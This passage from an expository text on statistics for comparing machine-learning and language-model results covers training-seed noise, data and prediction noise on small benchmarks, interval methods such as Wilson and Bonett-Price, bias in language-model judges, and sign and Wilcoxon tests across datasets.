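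Bouthillier and colleagues measured this effect on their five deep-learning tasks. Their standard, which they called the ideal estimator, repeats everything for each run, including the tuning and the random choice of training and test data. They compared it with up to 100 runs that shared one round of tuning and so needed less compute.

| What varied between the cheaper runs | Number of ideal runs they were worth |
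|---|---|
| Initial weights only | At most about 2 |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the tuning | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Varying only the initial weights, the usual practice, was the least informative approach. Varying the data and other random choices too takes no more computation, because the number of training runs stays the same. A hundred ideal runs, each tuned separately, took 1,070 hours of computation, about 51 times as long as the 21 hours for a hundred runs that shared one round of tuning. On some tasks the runs with shared tuning were nearly as good. On others, the shared tuning made them only as informative as two ideal runs, however many seeds were added.

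A significance test also gives too many false positives when all of a method's runs share the luck of a single tuning. Suppose that a researcher tunes each of two equally good methods once and then trains each from five sets of initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues found that, on average, tuning adds about as much variance as the initial weights. If the two variances are equal and there are no other sources, the true variance of the gap between the methods' mean scores is six times the value used in the t-test, because the spread between runs reflects only the variance from the weights. The false-positive rate is then about 37%, and with ten runs per method it is about 53%. These rates apply only to claims about the methods in general, while a claim about the two methods *with these particular settings* would have the usual 5% rate.

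Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing the two methods' runs, so that both runs in a pair use the same data split and the same seeds. They advise pairing when in doubt, since at worst it should do no harm.

Pairing is good advice for 29 runs but not for three. A paired t-test estimates the noise from only one difference per pair, so with three runs per method its threshold is 4.30 standard errors, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired test. Pairing then lowers the gap needed for significance only if the correlation between paired scores is above roughly 0.6, or about 0.3 with five runs. Running both methods once with the same seed does not replace several pairs, because the result may still depend on that seed.

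### Single runs, averages and the share of wins

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated three rules for deciding whether a new method is better. They used the variances from their five tasks and varied the true difference between the methods.

Under the first rule, a researcher trains each method once and concludes that the new one is better if its lead exceeds a fixed threshold, set at about two standard deviations to match the average improvement that published papers report. The second rule applies the same threshold to the average of 50 runs. The third uses the probability of outperforming, which is the chance that a run of the new method beats a run of the old one. The researcher concludes that the new method is better if a 95% interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. In the table, a missed improvement is a failure to choose a method whose true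 probability of outperforming is above 75%.

| Rule | False claims of superiority | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, fixed threshold | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, fixed threshold | Below 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

The 30% figure applies to the runs that save compute by sharing one round of tuning. With ideal runs, the third rule performed close to the best possible.

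In the simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues, averaging 50 runs misses more improvements than using a single run because the threshold stays fixed at two standard deviations of a single run's score. With 50 runs per method, the standard error of the gap between the averages is 0.2 standard deviations, so this threshold requires a lead of ten standard errors. If scores are normal, a method that wins 75% of single-run comparisons has a true lead of only 0.95 standard deviations. Its average therefore almost never passes the threshold, while a single run passes about a quarter of the time by luck. A one-sided 5% test on 50 independent runs per method would require a lead of only 0.33 standard deviations and would almost always detect this improvement. Bouthillier and colleagues note that a t-test corrects the threshold in this way. The simulation is thus a good argument against fixed thresholds,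 but it does not show that the probability of outperforming is a better criterion than a t-test.

The second half of their rule is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that the data do not rule out a win probability above 75%. Suppose that the new method wins 33 of 50 paired runs, or 66%. The 95% interval is about 53% to 79%, which satisfies both conditions, yet the data fit a true probability of 60% just as well as one of 72%. Evidence for a probability above 75% would require the *lower* end of the interval to exceed 75%.

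A method can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. If the old method always scores 80 and the new one scores 79 in 60% of runs and 90 in the rest, the new method loses most comparisons but averages 83.4. The share of wins may matter to someone who can train only once, but someone who can train ten times and keep the best model would prefer the new method.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per method, which should limit both error rates to 5% if the better method wins 75% of the time, their threshold. At the same win rate, the more usual 80% power takes 17 runs by the same formula. If the better method wins only 60% of the time, 95% power takes 181. The formula is for a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of one method with every run of the other. If the researcher only counts wins in 29 matched pairs, the power at a 75% win rate is about 83% instead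 of 95%.

### Training noise in a recent language model

Few researchers can afford 29 training runs of a large language model, so measurements of training noise in these models are rare. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports one for a model with 35 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active at a time. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) to reason in Greek. They repeated one fine-tuning recipe with three seeds and scored the resulting models on 1,000 Greek questions.

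| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The standard deviation of the average score is 4.4 points. Before this experiment, the researchers had compared recipes mostly by single runs and had interpreted differences smaller than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds. They withdrew five conclusions. With this much variation, two single runs of the *same* recipe would differ by about 5 points on average, and the gap would have to exceed 12 points to be significant at the 5% level. With three runs of each recipe, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

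*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that detecting its largest single-run difference, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per recipe, and that detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are very uncertain because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. The study's 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which means that detecting the larger difference could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per recipe.

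The scores may also not follow a bell curve. Two runs scored about 76 and one was nearly 8 points lower, which suggests that training occasionally fails. If a third of runs lost 8 points, two runs of the same recipe would differ by about 8 points in 44% of comparisons. But one failure in three runs is weak evidence for that rate, and the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Noise of this size also makes it hard to show that a change has *no* effect. The researchers trained one model on 15,607 examples they had selected for reasoning quality and another on the same number of randomly chosen examples. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0, and the researchers concluded that selection does nothing. If training noise was similar here, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −12 to +13 points, which includes the gain of more than 2 points they had predicted.

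One difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Across 15 separately trained models, those with and without a second phase of training differed by 6.9 points on average (p = 0.0008, permutation test). The difference was detectable even though it is smaller than the range between three seeds, because the comparison averages over many runs. This suggests that a researcher who has already trained many variants can use them as repeated runs, without training more, by grouping them by the choice of interest, as long as the other choices are balanced between the groups.

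Other measurements needed hardly any repetition. The median reasoning length varied by only about 20 words across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of about 11 words. The original model used 1,010 words, and the reduction of more than 850 words is so large that even a few runs are enough to establish it.

The researchers later trained one of the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while a control with random rewards showed no such change. The relevant noise for this comparison is the variation between repeated reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model. The three fine-tuning seeds had ranged from 3% to 41% on this measure, but that range does not apply here because the results before and after reinforcement learning share the same fine-tuning seed.

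## Comparisons based on a small test set

Most comparisons of language models involve models that nobody intends to retrain, so training noise does not affect them. The remaining sources of noise are data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the random sampling of answers. Repeating the evaluation reduces only the prediction noise, so a small test set still limits what a comparison can show.

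### What repeated answers can reduce

Suppose two models both have an average accuracy of 50%. The first always answers half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. The second has an even chance on every question. If each model answers 100 random questions once, both scores have a standard error of 5 points. If each answers those same questions many times, the second model's average approaches 50%, but the first model's average stays the same because all of its noise comes from which questions the test contains.

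Real models lie between these extremes. If a model answers question *i* correctly with probability pᵢ, the data variance is the variance of pᵢ across questions, and the prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With K answers to each of n questions, the standard error of the score is

√((data variance + prediction variance/K)/n).

Adding questions shrinks both terms, but sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second. The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated, which may not hold when many are built from the same template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that a model's score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10.

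The same formula works for a paired difference between two models. In one of Miller's examples, each model's probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Each model has a data variance of 1/12 and a prediction variance of 1/6. The random errors in the two models' answers are independent, so the prediction variances add up to 1/3. The variation in difficulty that the models share partly cancels in the difference, which leaves a data variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. Miller gives 1/9 instead of 1/12, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, and so slightly overstates the number of questions needed. The table uses 1/12, with 80% power and an alpha of 5%.

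| Answers per question | Minimum detectable effect with 198 questions | Questions needed to detect a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points | 3,630 |
| 2 | 10.0 points | 2,180 |
| 4 | 8.1 points | 1,450 |
| 10 | 6.8 points | 1,020 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 points | 730 |

With 198 questions, the minimum detectable effect cannot fall below 5.7 points, however many times each model answers them. For a fixed number of answers, new questions also give more statistical power than repeated ones. To detect a 3-point lead, each model needs 3,630 answers if every question is new, but 10,200 if it answers each question ten times. Repeated answers are therefore useful mainly when no new questions are available.

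Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions comes from the last row of this calculation, where he gets 969. That row assumes no prediction noise. A researcher can eliminate this noise on some multiple-choice tests by reading the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, but not when the model reasons at length before answering.

Lowering the temperature reduces prediction noise but, as Miller explains, may not reduce the total noise. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the probabilities are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The prediction variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one answer at the normal temperature, and averaging several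 answers per question can no longer reduce it. Wang saw this pattern in results on CRUXEval, a test of whether models understand short programs. Data noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was the larger part at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. A lower temperature can also change the model's accuracy, so the researcher is then measuring a slightly different system.

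### HumanEval's 164 programming problems

HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, has 164 problems. Wang works out what a comparison on this benchmark can show when two models each solve about half the problems.

1. Each model's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/164), or 3.9 points.
2. If the researcher treats the scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 3.9 × √2 = 5.5 points. A significant gap must exceed 1.96 × 5.5, or about 11 points.
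3. In a paired comparison of typical models, the standard error of the difference is only about 4 points, so a gap of 8 points is enough.
4. If the researcher also averages many answers to each problem, a standard error of 1 to 2 points remains, and a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

The last column of the table adds the minimum detectable effects.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance | Minimum detectable effect |
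|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 5.5 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

Pairing reduces data noise and averaging reduces prediction noise, which is why the combination helps so much more than either alone.

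*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) recommends repeating an evaluation until the confidence interval for the system's average performance is narrow enough or the budget runs out, and demonstrates the method on HumanEval. When each observation is a complete run of the benchmark, this interval accounts only for prediction noise. Enough runs can make it arbitrarily narrow, but in Wang's example a lead of less than 2 to 4 points could still be due to the choice of problems.

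### When only these questions matter

An interval from repeated runs is correct if nobody wants to generalise beyond the questions tested, as with Wang's published driving test or a particular open problem in mathematics. A company that needs an agent to perform the same 50 tasks every night can also ignore data noise.

People sometimes extend this exemption to small benchmarks of very hard tasks, because a model cannot solve such tasks by guessing. Wang accepts that one solution to an important open problem is convincing without any statistics. But if the tasks are that hard, models will nearly always fail, and failures do not help to rank them. Once models solve some of the tasks, the usual statistical standards apply. If one model solves five tasks that the other cannot, and the other solves none that the first cannot, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06. Getting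 below 0.05 takes at least six such tasks, however hard they are.

### Which source of noise is larger

Wang measured both kinds of noise by comparing every pair of models that had question-by-question results, more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks. Some benchmarks had only one answer per question, but MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had about 1,000, which was enough to separate the two kinds of noise accurately. Wang's charts leave out pairs whose scores differ by more than five standard errors, because it is clear which of those models is better.

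On most benchmarks, the noise in a paired difference depended almost entirely on the models' accuracy, which gives a rule of thumb:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Wang explains this with a simple model in which most questions are either very easy or very hard for a language model with accuracy p. Its probabilities of success across questions follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. For a single language model, the data variance and prediction variance are then each p(1 − p)/2. If two language models have equal probabilities of success on each question, pairing cancels the data variance. Their prediction variances add up to p(1 − p), the total variance of one model's score.

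The rule lets readers check a published comparison without access to the individual answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the difference between two agents that each solve about 70% should have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. A gap of less than about 4 points is then not significant.

Wang's simple model also explains why prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in the paired comparisons. Real models do not have identical probabilities, so some data noise remains after pairing, but on MATH500 its standard error was typically less than half that of the prediction noise. In one comparison of two models during training, evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the prediction noise's standard error. With one answer per task, the better model's lead was 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant. Averaging the answers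 from five consecutive stages of training raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. This is strong evidence about those two training runs, though not about the training methods.

Researchers often judge such a comparison by eye, from a chart of both models' scores during training. Every point on the chart uses the same questions, so the fluctuations in the curves don't show data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Two clearly separated curves are therefore convincing only if prediction noise is larger than data noise, as it was here.

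When models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test, their errors are nearly unrelated and the rule understates the noise. Wang studied only benchmarks that score answers for correctness and did not correct for related questions.

Many researchers measure prediction noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the answers to each question separately and averaging those variances. For 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores is about 500 times as variable as the question-level estimate, because the total scores reduce 500 answers to five numbers. The question-level method needs independent answers, so it does not suit training runs, where one seed affects every question.

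Average scores can also rank the wrong model higher for a given use. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B therefore averages 50% and A only 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A can be run repeatedly and will eventually solve every question, while B will still solve only half.

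### Test sets and claimed gains in 2020

Card and colleagues compared the size of test sets with the gains that researchers claimed on them. They collected 57 claims from 14 papers that reported improvements on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that was then a standard benchmark. To calculate the minimum detectable effects, they used the predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often a new model would disagree with the best existing one.

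| Task | Test questions | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

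On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was well below the smallest gain the test could reliably detect. The claimed gains were often over a model weaker than the best available, so Card and colleagues expected later gains to be even smaller.

Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% of the gains would have been significant. They predicted these figures from the trend in other papers' results because they did not have the individual answers. The true share with adequate power was probably lower, since published gains tend to be inflated by chance. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point.

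Many newer test sets are smaller than most GLUE test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, attribute this to the cost of questions that are hard and realistic enough for current models. One collection of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks. FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

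### Thirty competition problems

Mathematics competitions provide some of the smallest test sets in common use. AIME'24 has 30 problems and AMC'23 has 40, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine small models 20 times on each test set. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure must be a range rather than a standard deviation, because the score on 30 independently answered questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later results on AIME'24, most standard deviations were between 3 and 8 points.

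Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models whose developers had reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. Several started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs. The three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but in the re-test they gained only 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME'24. They concluded that in this group, only DeepScaleR was significantly better across benchmarks.

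The paper's evidence against the Open-RS claims is good, but one of its arguments is too strict. The argument is that the new models' scores lie within the range of the original model's individual runs. An average of ten runs varies much less than a single run, so a real improvement can easily fall inside that range. STILL-3 averaged 34.7%, a gain of 6.0 points. The standard deviations between runs were 4.8 points for the original model and 5.5 for STILL-3, so the standard error of the gain is √((4.8² + 5.5²)/10), or 2.3 points. The gain is significant on these 30 problems (p ≈ 0.02).

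DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME'24, with a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference between the two ten-run averages. That standard error includes only prediction noise, so the gain might not hold on other problems. If the paired data noise is half the prediction noise of a single-run comparison, the high end of what Wang typically found on MATH500, it adds a standard error of 4.1 points, which brings the total to 4.8 points and makes the gain not significant. Even after unlimited runs, a gain would have to exceed 8 points to be significant. The better evidence for DeepScaleR is that it scored higher on all six benchmarks in the re-test, including a gain of 8.0 points on the following year's AIME.

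Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. This is sensible because it reduces a standard deviation of 5 points to a standard error of 1.6, but it does not reduce the data noise. More runs also cannot correct for unequal test conditions. The same model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so a researcher who copies a competitor's score from a paper may be measuring a difference in hardware.

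A test set can be large enough to detect a difference on one measure but too small on another. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of five cooperating agents with a simpler one on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, generating every answer three times. The agents' answers were more complete by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.34). Their lead in correctness was 0.06 (95% interval −0.08 to +0.20). The interval for correctness implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.20, so reliably detecting a true lead of 0.06 would take roughly 1,100 questions. The paper therefore does not claim that the agents are more often correct.

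### Error bars below a few hundred questions

Miller recommends normal-theory error bars, the usual intervals of ±1.96 standard errors. They rely on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), by which the average of many independent measurements follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues agree that these error bars work with thousands of questions, but argue that people should stop using them for small test sets.

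The problem is easiest to see when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. The Wilson interval avoids both results. It includes every possible value of the true accuracy that is consistent with the observed score, using a standard error calculated from that value instead of from the observed accuracy. For 20 correct answers it runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 from 76% to 99%.

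Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations, each with 3 to 100 questions, to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% normal-theory intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as they are with few training runs. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating every accuracy as equally likely.

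The 92.5% is an average, and the figure varies widely with the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal-theory interval contains the truth about 94% of the time when the true accuracy is 50%, a shortfall that hardly matters in practice. When the true accuracy is 95%, it contains the truth only 88% of the time, and even with 500 questions only about 93%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore decline to name a number of questions above which the normal theory is safe. Wang considers more than 100 sufficient, which is reasonable for accuracies near 50% but not for a model that gets nearly everything right.

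In paired comparisons, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of questions. Suppose two models answer the same 30 questions and disagree on four, with model A right each time. The normal-theory interval for A's lead runs from 1 to 26 points, so the lead appears significant. But the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125.

Miller disagrees with this less than it seems, because he recommends the normal theory for tests with many questions and wants new benchmarks to have at least 1,000. The disagreement is about the many existing benchmarks that are far smaller. For those, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger case, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code and is no worse for large samples.

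Their case for Bayesian intervals is weaker. In the main simulations, they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. When they repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal-theory ones, but that is a low standard for a method meant to replace them.

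*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a broader comparison for samples of up to 100 questions, covering right-or-wrong answers, scores between 0 and 1, and five-point ratings. It included small random samples from real benchmark results. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all cases. For paired right-or-wrong answers, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 questions.

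For such answers, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single model and an interval by Bonett and Price for a paired difference. The Bonett-Price interval adds one imaginary question to each model's count of questions that only it answered correctly, then applies the normal formula. In the example with four disagreements, this interval runs from −2 to +27 points, which includes zero. In the simulations, it had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method, which also got worse beyond about 125 questions. Another interval was narrower on average, but Arawjo rejected it because its worst-case coverage fell to 80%.

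Worst-case coverage figures should be read with some caution because each is the lowest result from many simulated settings. The study reports 300 repetitions for the paired intervals. If that is the number per setting, a method with exactly 95% coverage would show about 91% in the worst of several hundred settings. The coverage of Bonett and Price's interval never fell below 90%, which is close to what a correct method would show, but a drop to 80% is too large to be explained by chance.

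Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses among these methods automatically and reports no statistics at all for fewer than 15 questions.

### When another language model grades the answers

Language models can grade thousands of free-form answers cheaply, which makes larger test sets practical, but they may systematically give higher scores to longer or more confident answers. If this bias gives one of two equally good models an undeserved 2-point advantage, adding questions makes a false claim of superiority more likely. With 500 questions and a standard error of 1.8 points, a test at the 5% significance level finds a significant difference about 20% of the time, compared with 94% of the time with 5,000 questions.

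Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees well with human graders on a sample of answers. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement, by several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range conventionally called "almost perfect". This is probably because a more consistent judge adds less random noise, so its bias stands out more.

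The remedy is to have people grade a random subset of the answers, use it to estimate the judge's bias, and subtract that bias from the result for the full set. The method is called prediction-powered inference. In simulations with many kinds of bias, it kept the false-positive rate near 5%. The number of human grades then largely determines the precision. If people grade a share *f* of the answers and the squared correlation between their scores and the judge's is ρ², the judge multiplies the value of the human grades by about

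1/(1 − ρ²(1 − f)).

When a judge model grades 1,000 answers and humans grade 50 of them, the combined grades are about as informative as 81 human grades if the judge has ρ² = 0.4. Even an excellent judge with ρ² = 0.8 raises that only to about 208, so 1,000 machine-graded answers are still a fairly small test set.

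## Comparisons across several datasets

A researcher who proposes a training method usually tests it on several datasets and wants to conclude that it is better in general, including on datasets nobody has tried yet. Whether it is better in this sense is the last question in Dietterich's list. To answer it, the researcher has to treat the datasets as a sample, as they would the questions in a single benchmark.

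### Why five datasets are only five observations

*A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies* (Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues, 2013) splits the variance of a measured difference between methods into variation in the true difference across datasets and measurement error on each dataset. More questions, splits or seeds reduce only the measurement error.

Suppose two methods are equally good on average over all datasets of some kind, but the true difference between them varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher picks five datasets with 10,000 questions each, and the methods disagree on 16% of the questions.

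1. The measurement error on each dataset is √(0.16/10,000), or 0.4 points.
2. The measured difference therefore varies between datasets with a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.4²), or 3.03 points.
3. The average over five datasets has a standard error of 3.03/√5, or 1.35 points.
4. If the researcher pools all 50,000 questions in one paired test, the test uses a standard error of only 0.18 points.
5. At an alpha of 5%, the pooled test finds a significant difference in about 80% of such comparisons.

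With a million questions per dataset, the true standard error would still be 1.34 points.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, points out that a test across datasets needs only one reliable score for each method on each dataset. The test's variance comes from the differences between datasets, so overlapping training sets within a dataset do not inflate the type-I error, as they can when methods are compared on a single dataset.

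Most studies use few datasets. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) cites a survey in which only 6% of the empirical results at NeurIPS and 8% at ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, used more than ten datasets. One reason is the computing time required, which in the health study was about 520,000 processor hours for 13 tasks. Only four of those tasks had enough data for the study's largest setting, 100,000 patients, and the paper suggests low statistical power as an explanation for the nonsignificant differences in that setting.

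### Are benchmark datasets a random sample?

Tests across datasets assume that the researcher drew the datasets independently and at random from the area the claim covers. Boulesteix and colleagues adopt this assumption for simplicity but doubt that it holds. Researchers may search their favourite database, which may contain too many small datasets or too many about one disease. According to *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), availability and computing requirements usually determine how many datasets a study includes.

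The datasets in a comparison may also be related. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class, counted 775 datasets in 73 papers. Many were versions of the same data, and grouping them left 491 sources. Only 41 of these sources accounted for half of all uses, and versions of one dataset, ecoli, appeared in 42 papers. A method that suits one version will probably suit the others, so the review advises against treating each version as independent evidence. A researcher could average the results within each source before testing.

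A more radical objection is that there is no population of datasets to sample from. A dataset for recognising poisonous mushrooms and one for screening credit applications have little in common except that they are in the same repository, so it is unclear what an average difference "over all datasets" would mean.

One reply is to narrow the claim to one kind of dataset, such as gene activity in tumours. Further datasets of that kind are fairly easy to imagine, and a researcher could even list the existing ones and draw from the list at random. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that a random sample of test examples from an underlying population can replace stricter assumptions.

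Another reply is to give up generalising to other datasets. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) argues for a similar limit in comparisons of AI agents. Without a list to sample from, or a good reason to treat the agents as interchangeable, the results describe only the agents named in the study. A significance test can still be useful. If two methods were equally good on every chosen dataset, each would be about equally likely to win on any one of them, as long as the choice of datasets did not depend on the results. A long run of wins by one method is therefore evidence that the methods differ on at least some of these datasets, but not that they differ on any others.

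I find no reply that rescues the broad claim "better in general" for a convenient collection of unrelated datasets.

### The sign test and the Wilcoxon test

Demšar illustrates the tests with C4.5, the decision-tree program that Dietterich also used. Its setting *m* is the minimum number of training examples allowed in a leaf. Demšar compares *m* = 0 with a value tuned on the training data. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, given in points out of 100.

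| Dataset | *m* = 0 | *m* tuned | Difference | Rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.3 | 76.8 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| Breast cancer | 59.9 | 59.1 | −0.8 | 7 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 95.4 | 97.1 | +1.7 | 9 |
| Contraceptive choice | 62.8 | 66.1 | +3.3 | 12 |
| Ionosphere | 88.2 | 88.8 | +0.6 | 5 |
| Iris | 93.6 | 93.1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Liver disorders | 66.1 | 66.8 | +0.7 | 6 |
| Lung cancer | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
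| Lymphography | 77.5 | 83.8 | +6.3 | 14 |
| Mushroom | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Primary tumour | 94.0 | 96.2 | +2.2 | 11 |
| Rheumatism | 61.9 | 66.6 | +4.7 | 13 |
| Voting | 97.2 | 98.1 | +0.9 | 8 |
| Wine | 95.7 | 97.8 | +2.1 | 10 |

The sign test counts only wins. In Demšar's example, tuning wins on ten datasets, loses on two and ties on two. He splits the ties evenly, which gives 11 wins out of 14, and calls the result significant at the 5% level. But his table of critical values is labelled two-tailed and contains one-tailed values. The two-sided p-value is 0.057. Researchers who drop the ties get 10 wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039, so significance at the 5% level depends on how they treat two datasets that favour neither method.

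The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test also uses the sizes of the differences, but only their order.

1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which tuning lost, plus half the ranks of the datasets with no difference. This gives 7 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 12.
3. Do the same for the wins, which gives 93.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value. For 14 datasets and a two-sided alpha of 5%, the smaller sum must be no more than 21.

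The difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.009. A paired t-test on the same differences gives 0.014.

Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test because a gain of one point may not mean the same thing on different datasets, and because a single extreme result can distort a t-test. If tuning had gained 26.3 points on lymphography instead of 6.3, the t-test's p-value would rise to 0.13, because the outlier would increase the estimated standard error proportionally more than it would increase the average gain. The Wilcoxon result would stay the same, since that gain already has the highest rank. However, unlike the sign test, the Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

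Some researchers count a win only if it is statistically significant on that dataset. Demšar objects that this discards evidence. If one method beat another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, nobody would attribute the result to luck.

### The smallest possible p-value

Demšar writes that the number of datasets can be as small as five. With five, however, neither exact test can reach significance at the two-sided 5% level. If the methods are equally good, the chance that one particular method wins on all five datasets is 1/32, and the chance that either does is 2/32, or 0.0625. This is the smallest two-sided p-value either test can produce with five datasets, however large the gains.

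| Datasets | Smallest two-sided p-value | Losses the sign test allows | Largest rank sum for the losses in the Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | Never significant | Never significant |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1 | 8 |

With five datasets, both tests therefore have a type-I error rate of zero and no power. With six, the new method must win on every one to reach significance. A method that beats its rival on 90% of all datasets would do so only 53% of the time.

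A one-sided test can reach a p-value of 0.031 with five datasets if the researcher chose the direction in advance. A t-test can also reach significance because it assumes a normal distribution.

### Demšar's experiments on power and replicability

Demšar tried the tests on real data, using 40 datasets and seven learning algorithms. For each pair of algorithms he drew ten datasets at random, applied the tests and repeated this 1,000 times. He weighted the draw towards datasets that favoured one of the two algorithms, to imitate a researcher who selects datasets that suit a method. The table shows how many of the 1,000 experiments gave a significant difference at one strength of this bias.

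| Comparison | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 with and without tuned *m* | 154 | 521 | 157 |
| C4.5 and naive Bayes | 178 | 662 | 171 |
| C4.5 and nearest neighbours | 151 | 618 | 110 |
| Naive Bayes and nearest neighbours | 2 | 102 | 1 |

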